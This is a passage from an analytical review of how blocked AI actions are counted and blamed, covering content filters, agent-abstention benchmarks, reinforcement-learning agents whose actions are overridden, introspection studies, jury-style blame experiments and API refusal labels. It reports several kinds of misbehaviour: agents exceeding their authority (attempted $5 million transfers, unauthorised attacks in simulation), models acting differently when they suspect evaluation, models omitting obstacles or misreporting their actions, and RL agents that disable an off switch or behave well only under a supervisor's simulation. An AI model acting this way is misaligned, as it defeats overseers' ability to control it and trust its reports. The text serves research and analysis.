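The benchmark *EnigmaForge* (2026) is an extreme example of requests being blocked before they reach the model. A content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to give the benchmark's problems to Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 records that got through. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would therefore greatly understate the model's ability, and counting them as refusals would be a mistake because the model never received those problems.

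### Agents with no gate

The most direct way to test whether a model holds back by itself is to give it a task it should not complete, without blocking it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair was safe to complete, and the other was the same except for one change that gave the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a failed tool. An agent that always acted, or always refused, would get no pair fully right.

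The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

For the tasks that agents should have declined, Liu and colleagues checked both what the agent did and what it told the user:

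| | Refused or asked for clarification | Did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Did not take the critical action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Took the critical action | 2.6% | 19.7% |

About half the tasks required only a report, so there was no critical action to take and the result depended entirely on the agent's answer.

Liu and colleagues count only the top-left cell as success, because an agent that stops silently leaves the user uninformed. But an agent can refrain without saying so. Some of the 17.8% may have refrained, while others may have lost track of the task.

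The agents correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, so they were not noticeably more careful when a mistake would change something. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool result had revealed it. In those cases, as in the study of harmful requests, the agents had the information but did not hold back.

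Three models also tried to transfer $5 million without proper grounds, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. The models did not refrain, since the balance stopped the transfers just as a gate would have, even though nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

Newer models may show more restraint. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra itself held back, but it may not do so in other settings. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

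Removing the gate also doesn't stop the model from expecting to be watched. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the newer model's system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model holds back because it suspects it is being tested, it may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

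### Learning when something overrides the agent's actions

Blocking an agent's actions repeatedly during training can change what it learns to attempt. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines this effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, rewards and probabilities for moving between states. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses action a in state s, and the environment carries out that action.

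Langlois and Everitt's modified-action version adds a function, P(a | π, s), for the probability that action a is actually carried out. Suppose a gate misses 17% of delete commands and replaces the rest with doing nothing. Then

P(delete | π, s) = 0.17 × π(delete | s).

An agent that always chooses to delete therefore deletes only 17% of the time.

They tested four training methods in a small artificial world. An agent chose between a real task and a simulated one, and could then complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The real task paid 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting the flaw, while the simulated task paid 0 and 1. Before the agent did the real task, a supervisor simulated its behaviour. If it cheated in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, at a cost of 3. Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs:

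| Training method | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

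Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the size of the update and γ the weight on future rewards. In this setting, a is the action that was carried out. If the agent tries to exploit the flaw and the supervisor aborts, the loss lowers the estimate for aborting, while the estimate for exploiting stays high. The "max" term also assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action. Q-learning therefore never learns to allow for the supervisor.

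The two versions of Sarsa replace the "max" term with the value of a particular next action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, so it also ignores the override. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. It learns that the real task tends to end in an abort and avoids it, but it still ignores the override when choosing its current action. Evolution strategies compare the total rewards of whole policies, so they favour whatever works with the supervisor in place, which here meant behaving well only in the simulation.

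Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failed attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor. Similarly, if a model's training doesn't account for the gate, its blocked commands are good evidence of what it would do without one. If its training does account for the gate, the model may hold back only because it has learned when attempts fail.

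Ignoring overrides has a drawback too, because an agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to itself. In another small world, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two methods learned to disable it. But when drinking whisky made an agent's later actions more random, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two avoided it.

The result depends on how developers record a blocked action. Langlois and Everitt note that even Q-learning would take the whisky into account if it learned from the action the agent chose and treated the interference as part of the world. A coding agent's session contains the command the model issued, followed by the denial. Training on such sessions would therefore probably teach a model to take the gate into account, although the 2021 experiments did not involve language models.

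Later work addresses parts of this problem. *Discovering Agents* (2022) places the overridden action between the agent's decision and its effect on the world, and notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override. Work on "shields", which keep learning agents from taking unsafe actions, covers two designs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shields that let the agent choose and then replace an unsafe choice, as in the stopped case. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes unsafe options before the agent chooses, much as Claude Code can remove a whole tool. An agent trained with this second kind of shield may never take an unsafe action even if it hasn't learned to avoid the danger.

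For shields that act after the agent has chosen an action, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the system's value estimator on the action carried out as well as the one proposed. By Langlois and Everitt's reasoning, an agent that learned only from the actions carried out could keep proposing an action that the shield always blocks.

### Inferring intent from a blocked command

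*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a causal definition of intention that can help explain why a model issued a blocked command. Roughly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some alternative would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

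In the stopped case, suppose the model values a repository without the old branches at 10 and one with them at 0, and believes its command will run. Issuing the command is then worth 10 to it, and holding back is worth 0. Holding back would also be worth 10 if the branches were going to disappear anyway, so by this definition the model intended to delete them.

We can apply the same test to a side effect. Suppose a colleague was certain to lose unmerged work whatever the model did, but the old branches would be deleted only if the model issued the command. Holding back would still be worth 0, so the model did not intend the loss. If exceeding its authority had no value to the model, it did not intend that either. This supports the earlier point that a model can try to delete branches without trying to go against the user.

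The calculation uses the model's beliefs rather than what happened, so the block doesn't affect these results, but the model's beliefs about the gate do. If the model thinks the gate misses 17% of such commands, issuing one is worth 0.17 × 10 = 1.7. If the branches were guaranteed to disappear in just those cases, holding back would also be worth 1.7. The model therefore intends the deletion only in the cases where the gate would miss the command, because in the others the branches survive whatever it does.

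Ward and colleagues prove that agents can intend only outcomes they believe they can influence. So a model that is certain its deletion will be blocked does not intend to delete anything, which fits von Wright's view of trying.

We usually can't observe a model's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. In one example, a user tells GPT-4 that they may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help.

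A tester could rerun the task and tell the model that a scheduled job will delete the old remote branches that night. If the model no longer issues the command, it probably issued it the first time to remove the branches. But it might also hold back because the new information reminded it that other people use them.

Ward and colleagues encountered this problem. GPT-4 translated some dangerous instructions but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the weapon described. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the danger until the user named the weapon, or the mention of the weapon may have made avoiding harm a higher priority.

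By this standard, some benchmarks use "intention" too loosely. *RiOSWorld* (2025) scores whether agents that operate a computer intend a risky action separately from whether they complete it. For phishing websites, the average scores were 99.2% for intention and 83.7% for completion. But an agent that enters a password on a phishing website may believe the site is real, in which case it intends only to log in.

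### What models report about their own actions

Another way to find out whether a model meant to do something is to ask it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 in experiments described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers gave a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but inserted a random word as its answer. They then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and it usually said the word was an accident.

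In other trials, the researchers added a representation of the inserted word, such as "bread", to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. The model then disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. The researchers used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and added representations of unrelated words as a control. Adding the inserted word's representation only after the inserted answer did not have the same effect. This suggests that the model judged whether the answer was its own partly by checking for signs that it had planned the answer.

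Products can also attribute text to a model that it didn't write, for example when a guard's standard refusal appears as the model's reply. The model might accept that refusal as its own if it had been about to refuse anyway, and disown it if it had been about to comply. The experiment used single words, so this is only a guess about refusals.

Other experiments give reason to doubt such reports. When researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detect it about 20% of the time with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models often detect an added concept but name the wrong one. A model's reports about itself can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek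 and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model normally denied noticing anything, although its activations contained clear signs of detection. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such detection is introspection. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too. The models may have noticed that something was unusual without being able to tell what had caused it. A model with the same weakness might notice that its work had gone wrong but not know whether it had changed its mind or been stopped.

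When a gate sends the model a denial, the model can report the block accurately by mentioning what it has read, without any introspection. But GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, according to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If a model omits a gate's denial in the same way, a user who finds the remote branches intact may assume that the model chose to keep them.

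Models also misreport what they did and why. In 2.6% of Liu and colleagues' runs, an agent took the critical action and still refused or asked for clarification, so the user could easily believe that nothing had happened. Mint reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had performed. Models can also present a choice as an inability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that said it was unable to do certain things, but the researchers inferred that it was avoiding them as a matter of policy.

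No published study appears to have directly tested whether models report an action blocked by another system layer as their own choice not to act. A researcher could block some of a model's commands, let it finish the task, and then ask why those actions never happened. The experiment should also include cases where the model had already decided to hold back, because then its claim that it chose not to act would be true.

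There also appears to be no study that directly tests whether models take more risks when told that another safeguard is in place. An experimenter could give a model the same vague request about old branches many times, sometimes telling it that a gate will check its commands and sometimes that nothing will. If the model issued more delete commands when it expected a check, some of its restraint would depend on believing it was the last safeguard.

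## Experiments on how people judge a blocked attempt

A blocked command is an attempt that does no harm, and psychologists have studied how people judge such attempts by humans. Researchers studying AI have mostly asked people about accidents that happened, so the evidence on blocked AI actions is partly indirect.

### Failed attempts and accidental harms

Two friends each drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and the other a child. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, notes that in Massachusetts the first driver could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison, although they seem to have behaved equally badly. He suspected that people use different information to judge how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserves.

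To test this, he had volunteers on a website read short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Versions of the story differed in whether she believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. When it didn't, it was only because the partner happened to let go. For each question, 160 people gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained.

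| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Wrongness depended almost entirely on what the agent believed and wanted, while blame and punishment also depended on whether anyone got hurt.

Cushman then changed the harmless endings so that Jenny's partner still let go of the metal, but picked up a different hot piece and got burned. Jenny had done nothing different, yet people gave her less blame and punishment than when nobody got burned.

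He found something similar with a story about an athlete who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts. With 200 people per version, 34.5% gave the athlete no prison time when the rival died, but only 19.5% did when he was unharmed. In a repeat with 100 people per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. Those who did give prison time gave similar sentences in both versions.

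Cushman explains this with two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. If something else caused the harm, the first process leads them away from the person who made the attempt, and some never go on to consider what he intended.

### What this predicts for the branch deletion

Suppose one group of people reads that a gate blocked the delete command, and another group reads that the command got through. If people judge AI systems as they judge Jenny, the two groups should find the command about equally wrong. The group that reads about the block should blame the model less, but still quite a lot if they think it expected to destroy other people's work. If a colleague deleted the same branches that evening, more people should say the model deserves no blame, even though its command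 was the same.

The model's beliefs should affect people's judgments even more than the outcome does. A model that mistakes a shared branch for its own doesn't expect to harm anyone, so people should judge it much more leniently than one that knows the branch is shared.

However, a denial doesn't show what the model believed, so people have to guess. Kupfer et al. (2026) point out in *Mental states* that people may infer an agent's state of mind from the outcome. Someone who learns that the branches survived may assume that the model meant no harm, and so find the command less wrong. Cushman mostly ruled this out by stating in his stories what the agent believed and wanted.

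The attempts in his stories also fail through luck or error, never because a safeguard stops them. An agent that knows about a safeguard may not expect its action to do harm, which could make the attempt seem less wrong. Cushman didn't ask whether anyone deserved credit for the lack of harm. His results therefore predict how people would judge the model in the stopped case, but not whether they would say that the gate or the whole system refrained.

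### Cars with two drivers

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad et al. (2020) studied an arrangement closer to a model and its gate. In the cars they described, a primary driver drove, and a secondary driver monitored the primary driver and could override a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

The secondary driver can fail in two ways, both of which kill a pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. In a mistaken intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian.

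In the first study, 786 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The table shows the average of the two ratings, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Primary and secondary driver | Missed intervention: primary | Missed intervention: secondary | Mistaken intervention: primary | Mistaken intervention: secondary |
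|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 74 | 74 | 21 | 84 |
| Human, machine | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |
| Machine, human | 57 | 73 | 16 | 87 |
| Machine, machine | 68 | 69 | 22 | 81 |

After a mistaken intervention, participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake, whether human or machine. After a missed intervention, both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine. The machine got less blame when it shared the car with a human than when the other driver was also a machine.

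This preference for blaming the human may be small. It was about 17 points in the first study and 11 in a later one that presented the crash as a newspaper article. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles, it was less than 3 points.

If the secondary driver stands for the gate, a missed intervention is a delete command that the gate lets through, and a mistaken intervention is a block that does damage, such as stopping a command that would have saved the only backup. Most false alarms only delay work, so the car crashes make mistaken blocks look worse than they usually are.

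The car with two machine drivers is the closest match to Claude Code in auto mode. Participants blamed the machine that failed to intervene about as much as the machine it failed to stop. The two ratings add up to more than 100, so participants did not divide a fixed amount of blame between the two machines. People might likewise blame both the model and the gate for a deletion that gets through.

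The car with a machine driver and a human monitor is more like the older arrangement, in which the user approved each command. Participants gave the machine in that car 57 and the human 73. Replacing the user's approval with a classifier may therefore lead people to blame the product more when something goes wrong, because no human shares control of the action.

None of these studies includes a secondary driver who corrects a mistake, which would be the equivalent of a blocked attempt. They show whom people blame when a safeguard fails or causes harm, but not whether people credit the safeguard, the driver or the car when the safeguard works.

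### Guilty knowledge in robots and companies

Cushman found that judgements of wrongness depend mostly on what the agent believes, so it matters whether people think an AI can believe or know anything. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about a farm whose potato fields are managed by Jarvis. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater, and in some versions knows that it does. Many people fall ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if it is rainy.

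When the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants agreed that Jarvis knew, to about the same degree for all three agents. They might have meant "knew" loosely when judging the robot, so Stuart and Kneer also offered other wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants did not favour these wordings for the robot any more than for the human. They were less willing to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, and their average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale for every agent.

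People would therefore probably accept that a model knew its command would delete shared branches, without concluding that it wanted to harm anyone. They might also attribute knowledge to Claude Code as a whole, since they attributed it to a company. But no part of the company in the story opposes another, so the study doesn't show what people would say if one department had ordered the fertiliser and another had cancelled the order. That case would be more like a gate blocking a model.

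The results for blame partly conflict with the prediction from Cushman. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this an inverse outcome effect. They suggest that people look beyond the robot for a responsible human after a real harm, but have less need to find one when harm is avoided by luck. If this also applies to blocked commands, people might blame a model more when the gate stops it from deleting the branches than when the deletion goes through.

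That evidence is weak. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and was not significant when it didn't. The experiment used only one story, about 43 people read each of its twelve versions, and rain isn't a safeguard that somebody built.

A better test would describe the same delete command to several groups and vary only whether a gate blocked it, a network fault stopped it, or it went through. Cushman's results predict the most blame when the command goes through and deletes the branches, while the inverse outcome effect predicts the least blame in that case. The researchers could also ask participants who, if anyone, refrained.

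### Dividing blame among the parts, the maker and the user

People's judgements may also depend on whether a description presents an AI product as one thing or several. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. In one version the AI is a single system. In another, a language model plans the hack and directs a separate "agentic tool", which carries it out. Participants from the UK and US rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

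| | AI as one system (56 people) | AI in two parts (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 28 |
| AI system | 74 | – |
| Language model | – | 70 |
| Agentic tool | – | 79 |

Participants blamed the tool more than the model that had planned the hack, perhaps because the tool was closer to the harm. Describing the AI as two parts also greatly reduced the blame on the user, although the user's actions were the same. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 93 and that of each part of the AI at about 50.

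In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants then blamed the user less but judged the AI about as harshly as before. These experiments suggest that a company could shift blame away from users just by describing its product as a model and a gate rather than as one AI. But neither part of the AI in the story was a safeguard, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a gate.

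A more realistic way to measure blame is to have people divide a fixed amount of it, as juries sometimes do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Each person judged two of four cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it.

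About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In a case about lost data, one participant gave it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". They disagreed about whether to blame the model for attempting the deletion or the deployer for failing to prevent it.

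Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Keeping the same proportions without the AI would have given the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The juror instead gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell even though the AI was its product.

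The victim's or user's share of the blame rose in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. In 26 of the 95 verdicts where the comparison was possible, it rose by more than proportional scaling would explain. So people who say "the AI" is to blame when a gate misses a command wouldn't necessarily hold the company responsible for the model's share.

People may also assign little responsibility to whatever controls what someone else can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI either left all six possible actions available or cut them to four, two or one. Participants' ratings of the AI's and its developer's responsibility did not differ between these conditions. The AI restricted a human, whereas a gate restricts a model, but the result is a reason not to assume that people hold whatever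 limits the options responsible for the outcome.

### How users read a refusal

Users often learn about a block only from a refusal message or a missing answer. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, notes that people can interpret a missing response as a refusal and so treat a technical fault as a moral matter. If a safety check times out, for example, a user may think the AI objected to the request even though no component had evaluated it.

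The wording of a refusal also affects how people react. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 600 people viewed refusals less negatively when the AI explained them. How often the AI refused made no significant difference overall. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), earlier user studies found that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives.

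These results show how people feel about refusals, not which component they think refused. But they give companies a reason to add an explanation to a filter's standard message, which could make the message look more like the model's own decision. If the message reads "I can't help with that because it could hurt someone", a user may credit the model with concern for others even if the model had started to write the harmful answer.

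### What these judgements can establish

Experiments like these show how people use words such as "knew" and "blame" and whom they are likely to hold to account, but not whether a model had an intention. Participants read that the robot knew about the pollution, so their agreement that it knew is not evidence that robots know things.

Blame is not a reliable sign that people think an AI has a mind. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. Both ratings were at most weakly correlated with how much fault participants assigned to the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance.

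Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken when they blame machines, but argue that the practice will eventually gain moral and legal significance if it becomes widespread. Their reasons are that blame is a social phenomenon and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. They compare AI systems to companies, which people treat as able to act, intend and deserve blame, even though companies may lack some of the mental traits this seems to require.

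This reply is more convincing about responsibility than about intention. If people agree that a company must answer for every command its gate misses, their agreement helps to make the company responsible, but agreeing that a model intended something doesn't give the model that intention. On the interpretationist view, an intention has to help predict what the model will do, and a popular belief about the model could predict its behaviour badly.

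Even for responsibility, the practice would have to be fairly stable, and so far it isn't. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study often shifted fault to users and victims after learning that the AI could not bear it. Carro and Lagnado found that participants blamed the user much less when the AI consisted of two parts. Someone who thinks practice partly determines responsibility could reply that people have had little time to develop a practice for AI systems. Until they do, surveys can help predict whom the public will blame for a deletion, but they give little support to any answer about who ought to be responsible.

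## How companies and testers record a block

Companies write the messages that users see after a block and the codes that developers find in their logs. The wording often makes the block look like the model's own decision.

### Answers that disappeared

In February 2023, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. He asked what its "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, might like to do. The chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, including hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The list then vanished, and a new message appeared: "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic." A later answer, about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, disappeared in much the same way.

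In his column, which Townhall quotes, Roose wrote that Microsoft's "safety filter appeared to kick in". Fox News reported that the chatbot "quickly deleted its message". Roose's version is more plausible because a stock message replaced the text. He had good reason to write "appeared", since he could see the text appear and disappear but not which component removed it.

If a filter removed the list, it acted too late to stop the chatbot from telling Roose what was on it. He had already read the list, and the filter only cleared it from the screen.

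It is less clear who the "I" in the apology is. Someone at Microsoft presumably wrote the sentence in advance, and software displayed it in place of the chatbot's answer. The sentence is false if "I" means the model, which had just discussed the topic. It is closer to the truth if "I" means Bing as a product, though "I won't" would be more accurate than "I don't know how". Similarly, a publicist who deletes an actor's rant may post a first-person apology from the actor's account without the actor knowing.

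The AI Incident Database reproduces hidden instructions in which Microsoft gave the model the internal name Sydney but told it to keep that name private and identify as "Bing Search". The model's answers and the stock apology were therefore both meant to come from Bing, and a user could not reliably tell them apart by their wording.

In the transcript the Times published, Roose suggested to the chatbot that a safety override had stopped it, and the chatbot falsely denied having stopped at all. It may not have had the information to answer correctly. If Microsoft's software removed the list from the conversation the model reads but left the apology in, that conversation showed the model declining, with no sign that anything had stopped it.

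The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app, which became popular worldwide in January 2025, behaved similarly on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Users saw its R1 model begin an answer, and then the app replaced the answer with a message that the question was beyond its current scope. But DeepSeek had also released R1's weights, so people could run the model without the app, which they couldn't do with Bing.

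Outside the app, R1's answers were not deleted. The model still refused some questions, or answered them with the government's position, because training had built those responses into its weights. Changing those responses took more training, which the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 for a version it called R1 1776. The app's filter had deleted answers, while the remaining refusals came from the model, but a user of the app might have thought that DeepSeek was declining to talk in both cases.

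### The label "refusal"

Each response from Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers send requests to its models, includes a stop reason, a short code for why the text ended. When a classifier cuts off an answer, the code is "refusal". When the model itself refuses, Anthropic sends the refusal as ordinary text, which would normally end with the code "end_turn". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that code as meaning Claude completed its response naturally. A developer who searched a log for "refusal" would therefore find the answers a classifier had cut off but miss the model's own refusals.

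Anthropic's explanations of the code have changed over time:

| Source | Explanation of "refusal" |
|---|---|
| *Handling stop reasons*, 2025 | "Claude refused to generate a response due to safety concerns." |
| Developer guide, March 2026 | "The model declined to fulfill the request." |
| *Stop reasons and fallback*, current | "Claude declined to respond." |

The March version is the hardest to defend, because in it Anthropic says that the model declined. "Claude" could at least mean the whole product, and Anthropic adds on the current page that safety classifiers return this code. The sample code in both *Handling stop reasons* and its successor also describes Claude as having "declined to respond", then prints a message that Claude "was unable to process this request". These descriptions conflict, because someone can decline only what they are able to do, and neither fits a model that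 a classifier cut off halfway through an answer.

Anthropic's use of the label fits neither the view that the whole system refuses nor the view that only the model can. The whole-system view could defend labeling a block by any part of the service as a refusal by Claude, since developers deal with Claude as a service. That is a reasonable way to run an API, but the model's own refusals should then carry the label too. If only the model can refuse, the label belongs to those refusals alone.

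Older logs may be harder to interpret. Bricken, Murag and Grace wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both produce the code "refusal", and that a separate category field identifies the classifier. This conflicts with Anthropic's current table of refusal types, which covers later models and is probably the better guide to how the API works now. A log entry from June 2026 with the category "cyber" almost certainly records a classifier block. An entry with no category could record either a classifier block or the model's own refusal, because Anthropic leaves the category empty for some classifier blocks.

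OpenAI and Google use different labels:

| | A filter stops the answer | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "refusal" | Ordinary text |
| OpenAI (Chat Completions) | "content_filter" | A separate "refusal" field in some settings, otherwise ordinary text |
| Google (Gemini) | "SAFETY", among other codes | Ordinary text |

OpenAI uses "refusal" for what the model does, while Anthropic uses it for what a classifier does, so counts of "refusals" from the two companies measure different things. Google has a separate field for prompts that its filters block before the model answers, which makes it easier to tell these prompts apart from answers that were stopped.

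The message that users read after a block may come from an app's developer rather than from any of these companies. In 2025, Anthropic sent no explanation with a blocked response and told developers to write their own. If a shopping app then replied "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", its developer had probably written the sentence. Anthropic now supplies a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", without naming who declined the request.

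### What the model can know about a block

Anthropic instructs users to remove or rephrase a blocked turn because a flagged turn left in the history sets off the classifier again. Sending the same conversation back to the same model therefore usually leads to another block.

If the developer removes or rephrases the turn, the model reads a conversation in which the question is missing or milder, with no sign of the original.

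A model can give up an action because of a block only if it learns about the block. This can happen with Claude Code's permission gate, which sends the model a denial, but not with these classifiers, unless the developer adds a note about the block to the conversation. Without such a note, asking the model afterwards why it stopped is of little use, because it has to answer from an edited history and any explanation it gives is a guess.

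When a fallback model continues another model's interrupted answer, Anthropic does not give it the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls, so it can finish the sentence without any record of what the first model was going to do next.

The user's words may not have caused the block. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic says the checks also cover memory, web search results and files. If a downloaded file contains a passage about malware, a user who asked an innocent question may read that Claude declined the request, although the question itself did not trigger the classifier.

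### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Fable 5 adds classifiers for areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. So if Fable 5 doesn't answer a question that Mythos 5 does, the cause must be in the product outside the model's weights.

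When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Through the API, the same flag produced no answer unless the developer had set up a fallback. Because the app still answered, it refrained at most from answering with its strongest model.

Anthropic usually tests a model's alignment without its blocking layers. For Fable 5, it also ran about 440 investigations with the classifiers on, in which another model tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible than Opus 4.8, but requests had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations. In the main tests, without classifiers, the same weights had been about as susceptible as Opus 4.8, so the improvement probably came from the classifiers rather than from a more restrained model.

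Anthropic's descriptions of fallback differ on what makes the switch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says "the system switches to a less capable model" in one paragraph and "the model re-routes the user's request" in another. A model can't re-route a request it never received. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers the later Opus models, says Claude "re-runs" the blocked request on a less capable model, which is accurate only if "Claude" means the product. The apps label each such response with the model that answered, which is more informative than any of these verbs.

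In an August 2026 update to its biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic described no change to Fable 5 itself, so counting those fallbacks as the model's refusals would make it look as though the model had become far more willing to discuss biology.

The API's record of fallback is more detailed than the notice in the apps. When Anthropic's servers carry out the fallback, the response lists each model's attempt and how many tokens it produced. If the developer isn't streaming the answer and a classifier interrupts the first model, the response leaves out what that model wrote but still includes its token count. A count of zero means the block came before any output, while a higher count, such as 200, means the model had started writing. The count doesn't show whether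 the model was writing a dangerous answer, a harmless one, or a refusal.

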